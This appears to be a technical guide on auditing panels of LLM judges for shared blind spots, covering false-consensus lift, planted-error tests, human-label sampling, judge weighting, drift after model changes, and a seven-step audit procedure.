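If a good check takes little effort, as running a test suite often does, the operator should run it on every item. The decision is harder when each check needs an expert or a document that somebody has to find.

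### False-consensus lift

*JuryProbe* measures how often all the judges on a panel miss the same error, and uses the result to decide whether the claims the panel accepts need checking. The researchers took true claims from FEVER, a dataset of factual claims with supporting evidence, and changed a number or a name in each. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) then judged the claims without any sources to consult. All three accepted, for example, that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013, when the correct date was July 12.

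The first measure is the phi correlation between the judges' misses, calculated only on planted errors. The second is the false-consensus lift:

lift = share of planted errors that every judge missed / product of the judges' individual miss rates

If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, all three should miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If all three actually miss 5% of errors, the lift (the actual rate divided by the expected rate) is 5/0.8 = 6.25.

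The accuracy of each judge doesn't determine how often both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, but on 5% if the weaker reader shares all of the better reader's errors.

| Planted error | Errors tested | All three judges missed | Expected if independent | Lift |
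|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Wrong name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18.13 |
| Wrong attribute | 296 | 0.3% | 0.006% | 54.55 |

The lift is highest where false consensus is rarest. The panel unanimously accepted five times as many wrong numbers as wrong names, even though wrong numbers have the lowest lift. The lift of 54.55 comes from a single claim. An operator should therefore use the lift to see whether the judges share blind spots, and the rate in the third column to see how much harm the blind spots do.

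These figures cover only errors that GPT-4o could spot, which excludes some of the hardest. Over all 300 planted errors of each kind, the lift was 2.69 for numbers, with a correlation of 0.40, and 13.19 for names, with a correlation of 0.37.

### Three thresholds and what they miss

*JuryProbe* treats a panel as high-risk if it meets three conditions on the planted errors:

- the average correlation of misses is above 0.15
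- the lift is above 1.5
- the p-value is below 0.05 in a test that shuffles each judge's misses among the errors 3,000 times and counts how often chance produces as much false consensus.

The researchers chose these limits after looking at early results for wrong numbers, then fixed them before the main tests. They split each set of claims in half at random ten times, using one half to assess the panel and the other to see what happened. The rule called the panel high-risk in all ten splits for wrong numbers, wrong names and a set of scientific claims. For wrong attributes and two other sets, it did so in eight of the ten. The same judges can therefore pass or fail on the same kind of error depending on which examples the operator plants.

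The rule can also pass a panel that often accepts errors, because it tests whether the judges share errors rather than how frequently they make them. Three independent judges that each miss half of all errors will unanimously accept 12.5% of them, but their lift is only 1. If three identical judges each miss 90%, the panel unanimously accepts 90% of errors with a lift of 0.9/0.729 = 1.23, which is still below the limit. An operator who adopts these thresholds should also limit the rate of false consensus.

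### Checking accepted claims against a reference

When the panel is high-risk, *JuryProbe* has the same three judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. Claims the majority rejected stay rejected. The table compares this policy with others on claims that the researchers hadn't used to assess the panel. Half of these claims were false.

| Policy | Wrong numbers accepted | True claims accepted | Wrong names accepted | True claims accepted |
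|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reference | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Accept only if unanimous | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Check only disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Check what the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Checking disagreements recovered many true claims but accepted exactly as many false ones as requiring unanimity did. Checking the accepted claims removed all the false ones. Compared with checking everything, it used 50% fewer calls to the judges for numbers and 62% fewer for names. The results would have been the same without the three thresholds, which only determine whether to switch the checks on.

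Checking only accepted claims reduces the number of checks, but the panel wrongly rejects about four in ten true claims, and nobody looks at them again. At these rates, checking only accepted claims is better than checking everything if a reference costs more than 29% to 42% of the value of accepting a true claim. (*JuryProbe* gives the same figures but says "below", which can't be right, since skipping checks makes more sense when they are expensive.) If only 10% of claims are false, the break-even cost rises to 79% to 87%, because more of the rejected claims are true. For many operators with good references, checking everything will be the better choice.

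### When the panel could go unchecked

As a negative control, the researchers used a case where the rule should require no checks: claims that contradict themselves, so a judge can spot the error without looking anything up. The rule triggered no checks in any of the ten splits. This saved about 85 references per 300 claims, or 28%, and the panel accepted 1.3% of the false claims, compared with 0.9% if checks had been used.

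The judges did much worse here when they were given a reference for every claim. They accepted 13.8% of the false claims, perhaps because they compared each claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction within the claim. This supports *JuryProbe*'s rule that a reference can overturn acceptances but not rejections.

But the control is artificial, and *JuryProbe* doesn't identify any natural set of claims on which an operator can safely trust the panel's agreement. It also offers no guarantee about the error rate of a panel that passes.

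Larger judges were no safer than the small ones. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small panel unanimously accepted 10, while a panel with two models of about 70 billion parameters and one of 27 billion accepted 21. When the larger panel had full abstracts as references, its majority accepted only 2.

Results also depend on the quality of the references. When a simple keyword search supplied the evidence for the scientific claims, the small panel still accepted only about 2% of the false ones. But it accepted 30% to 33% of the true ones, down from 60% without references, because the search often failed to find the supporting passage.

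### How many unanimous acceptances are wrong

The rate of false consensus on planted errors measures how often the panel accepts a wrong item. An operator needs to know how often an accepted item is wrong, which also depends on the share of incoming items that are wrong.

Suppose 10% of items are wrong, and the panel unanimously accepts 70% of the right ones and 8% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 items, it accepts 630 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 8/638 = 1.3% of its unanimous acceptances are wrong. If persuasion raises the acceptance rate for wrong items from 8% to 20%, the panel accepts 20 wrong ones, and 20/650 = 3.1% of its unanimous acceptances are wrong.

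In general, if π is the share of items that are wrong, a the share of right items that the panel unanimously accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

share of unanimous acceptances that are wrong = πf / [πf + (1 − π)a]

In this example, the share of items accepted unanimously rises only from 63.8% to 65.0%, so someone monitoring the agreement rate would hardly notice that the errors had more than doubled. The source of the items matters just as much. If the panel starts grading a weaker model that gets 30% of items wrong, 4.7% of unanimous acceptances are wrong without persuasion and 10.9% with it.

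A low share of wrong items also makes a lenient panel look accurate. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find flawed sentence pairs in a set where 5.5% were flawed. A three-model panel was right on 94.9% of the pairs but found only 11% of the flawed ones, while a single human judge found 47%. A panel that never flagged anything would have been right on 94.5%. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warns about the same problem in guidance on auditing judges.

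### How many errors to plant

If a panel reaches no false consensus on n planted errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-consensus rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 300 planted errors, the limit is about 1%. The last column shows what this limit implies if 10% of items are wrong and the panel unanimously accepts 70% of the right ones.

| Planted errors, none unanimously accepted | False consensus could still be | Unanimous acceptances that could be wrong |
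|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.05% |

These limits apply only to the kind of error that the operator planted. *JuryProbe*'s panel, for example, was six times as likely to accept a wrong number as a wrong name. If 300 planted errors are divided equally among three kinds, the limit is 3% for each kind. Near-copies of one error provide less evidence than separate errors.

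The operator can instead have people check a random sample of the items that the panel unanimously accepted. This measures the share of wrong acceptances directly and includes kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it takes many more labels than planted errors do to detect a change. In the example, persuasion would raise the expected number of errors in a sample of 300 acceptances from about 4 to 9, and the 95% intervals for the error rates overlap (0.5% to 3.4% and 1.6% to 5.6%). Among 300 planted errors, it would raise the number unanimously accepted from 24 to 60, a much clearer change. Planted errors are therefore better for detecting whether the panel has become worse, while random checks can show whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

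### Choosing which items people label

The sample for human checking has to be random, because any other selection method can miss errors that the judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines many model labels with a smaller number of human ones. In simulations, the researchers made all the judges fail together on about 8% of items. The error estimates remained valid because they rest on the random human labels. The judges affect only how many human labels the method needs. The tests used 500 to 1,500 human labels, or 5% to 15% of the items.

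An operator can't skip this work by reusing error rates from an earlier project. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rate can depend on what it reads, so a rate measured on one AI agent's work may be wrong for another's. It also recommends having humans check a random sample in which each item has a known probability of selection.

Fewer human labels may be enough if the question is only whether a judge is good enough to join the panel. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use synthetic labels to choose a small set of items on which the judge's measured reliability matches its reliability on the whole collection. People then label only that set. This method was better than random selection at deciding whether a judge was above a required standard. It is riskier for finding false consensus, because if the synthetic labels share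 the judge's mistakes, they can't direct the selection towards the items the judge got wrong.

*DIAL* (2026) reduces the number of human labels needed in another way. It estimates a few corrections to the judges' preferences instead of a separate human score for every item, so people don't need to compare every item. The accuracy of the result depends on how well those few corrections account for the differences between human preferences and the judges'.

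Human labels can also be wrong. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates how each human rater tends to err, but with one expert and one crowdworker, it could barely tell their patterns apart. If only one person labels each item, a disagreement with the panel could be either side's mistake, so a second person should check the disputed items and some of the undisputed ones.

### Which people the panel agrees with

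A judge's agreement with humans can depend almost entirely on which humans the operator asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was being scored, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07.

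Each crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.62, so the crowd wasn't scoring at random. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, and using a larger judge didn't help. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

The experts' labels share a weakness with panels of models. The experts scored the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Narayanan doesn't establish that either group was right. Operators should choose people who can judge the quality that matters, collect their labels without letting them see one another's scores, and say who they were when reporting agreement.

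Merging several people's scores into one label can hide how much they disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also treats the judge as one more rater and compares how closely it agrees with each person to how closely people agree with one another. An item on which experts split evenly shouldn't count as a test of the panel, though an operator may still want a person to decide it.

### Finding the risky items without labels

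An operator might hope to check only those unanimous verdicts that look doubtful. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each item a risk score without using any known answers. The score combines three signals:

- how uncertain the panel is overall
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far it departs from what the other judges' responses would predict
- how much the judges' preferences move when the answers change places or the instructions change.

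Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk is 1 minus the geometric mean of the percentiles' distances from 1. This gives one strong warning more weight than a plain average would. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71, while their plain average is 0.63.

| Dataset | Majority verdicts wrong, all items | Majority verdicts wrong, safest half |
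|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The score can help decide which items a person should check first. But even in the half it rated safest, between 6% and 24% of the verdicts were wrong, which is far too many to accept unchecked in most settings. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that the first signal can stay low when judges confidently share an error. The third may catch some of these cases if the error depends on the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions, but it won't help when all the judges make the same error regardless of order or wording.

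### Dropping weak judges or weighting them

An operator can also use known answers to decide how much weight to give each judge. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that an operator with labelled items should keep weak judges and learn how far to trust them. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the errors are independent and the operator knows to reverse its verdicts. Li's method weights the judges by their record on labelled items, then adjusts the combined result so that, for example, verdicts with a stated probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

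Li reports that the full panel gave better probabilities than a selection of the most accurate judges in nearly every comparison, and recommends using the full panel when at least about 30 labels are available. The size of the benefit is hard to believe. The reported losses imply that the adjusted panel typically assigned the right answer a probability of about 98% or more, although the unadjusted panel was right only 74% of the time on one dataset. An error in coding the answers could produce such figures. Before the adjustment, keeping only the three best judges raised accuracy on that dataset from 74% to 80%, so an operator who needs verdicts rather than probabilities may do better with fewer judges.

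The number of labels also limits how many judges are worth including. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that each extra judge may add information but also uses up labels, because the operator needs some labeled items to learn how the judge behaves and others to confirm that including it helps. With a few hundred labels, a small panel with well-measured errors is easier to trust than a large one.

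Human labels may be best used to correct the panel's estimates rather than to choose its members. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes work on judging model feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. A correction based on human labels for five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours of work, reduced the largest error in the estimates to 1.2%, half that of the best uncorrected panel. The correction makes the overall estimate more accurate but doesn't show which individual acceptances are wrong.

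### Changes that make old results unsafe

*JuryProbe* tests what happens when new kinds of error arrive after a panel has passed. The panel first passed the thresholds on self-contradictory claims. The researchers then replaced some of the false claims with other kinds and applied the thresholds again to a new set of planted errors.

| False claims after the change | Flagged with 25 planted errors | With 50 | With 95 |
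|---|---|---|---|
| 25% wrong numbers | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 25% wrong names | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All wrong numbers | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All wrong names | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

An operator who kept relying on the original pass would have accepted 42.9% of false claims, up from 1.3%, when all the false claims were wrong numbers. Small repeat tests often missed the change, and even tests with 95 planted errors sometimes missed it when only some of the false claims were new.

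A new version of a judge can matter as much as a new kind of item. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, tested five changes of model version, and each made the judge detectably harsher or more lenient. One provider also changed a model's availability during the study, which the researchers noticed because they kept sending the judges a fixed set of test items, known as canaries.

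An operator also can't assume that a more expensive replacement is safer. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), judges compared 23 pairs of AI systems in which people clearly preferred one system. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably matched the human preference on 22 pairs. Claude Opus did not reliably match it on 8 pairs, and GPT's Luna model did not on 16. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge didn't fix this.

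### An audit in seven steps

Before starting, the operator should decide what share of accepted items may be wrong. This tolerance depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance causes, so it cannot be taken from a study. The example below uses 1%.

If 10% of items are wrong and the panel unanimously accepts 70% of the right ones, it can unanimously accept up to 6.4% of the wrong ones (the false-consensus rate) while keeping errors to 1% of unanimous acceptances. To be 95% confident that the false-consensus rate is below that limit, the panel should unanimously accept no more than 11 of 300 planted errors. When people check a random sample of 300 unanimous acceptances, they should find no errors, since even one would leave a possible error rate of 1.6%.

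| Step | Stop automatic acceptance if | Where the cut-off comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect and save blind votes | A judge gives a readable verdict on fewer than 90% of items | Li |
| 2. Compare each judge with blind human labels on randomly chosen items | The squared correlation is below 0.2 | *How to Run Statistics* |
| 3. Plant 300 errors of each important kind and collect blind votes | All three *JuryProbe* limits are exceeded, or false consensus could exceed what the tolerance allows | The three limits: *JuryProbe*. The number 300 and the tolerance: judgement |
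| 4. If judges see one another's votes, repeat step 3 with exposed votes and a planted wrong member | False consensus could exceed what the tolerance allows, or is clearly higher than in the blind votes | Judgement |
| 5. Have people check 300 randomly chosen unanimous acceptances | The possible error rate is above the tolerance | Judgement |
| 6. Begin accepting unanimous blind votes, but keep checking a random 5% | The possible error rate in recent checks rises above the tolerance | 5%: the lowest rate tested in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference*. The tolerance: judgement |
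| 7. Send the canaries regularly, and repeat steps 1 to 5 after any change to a model, a prompt or the source of the items | Verdicts on the canaries change more than they do on exact repeats, or the new tests are incomplete | Judgement |

The cut-off in step 2 comes from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), where a judge below it is treated as too poor to be worth combining with human labels. The cut-off corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45, so it excludes only bad judges. The paper also warns against improving a judge's prompt on the items that will later be used to test it, so an operator who changes a prompt after a failed step needs new items for the next attempt.

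After automatic acceptance stops, people can still use the panel's blind votes to decide which items to check first, but every item the panel accepts needs to be checked with a test, a trusted reference or a human reviewer. Items it accepted since the last successful audit need the same check, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were wrong.
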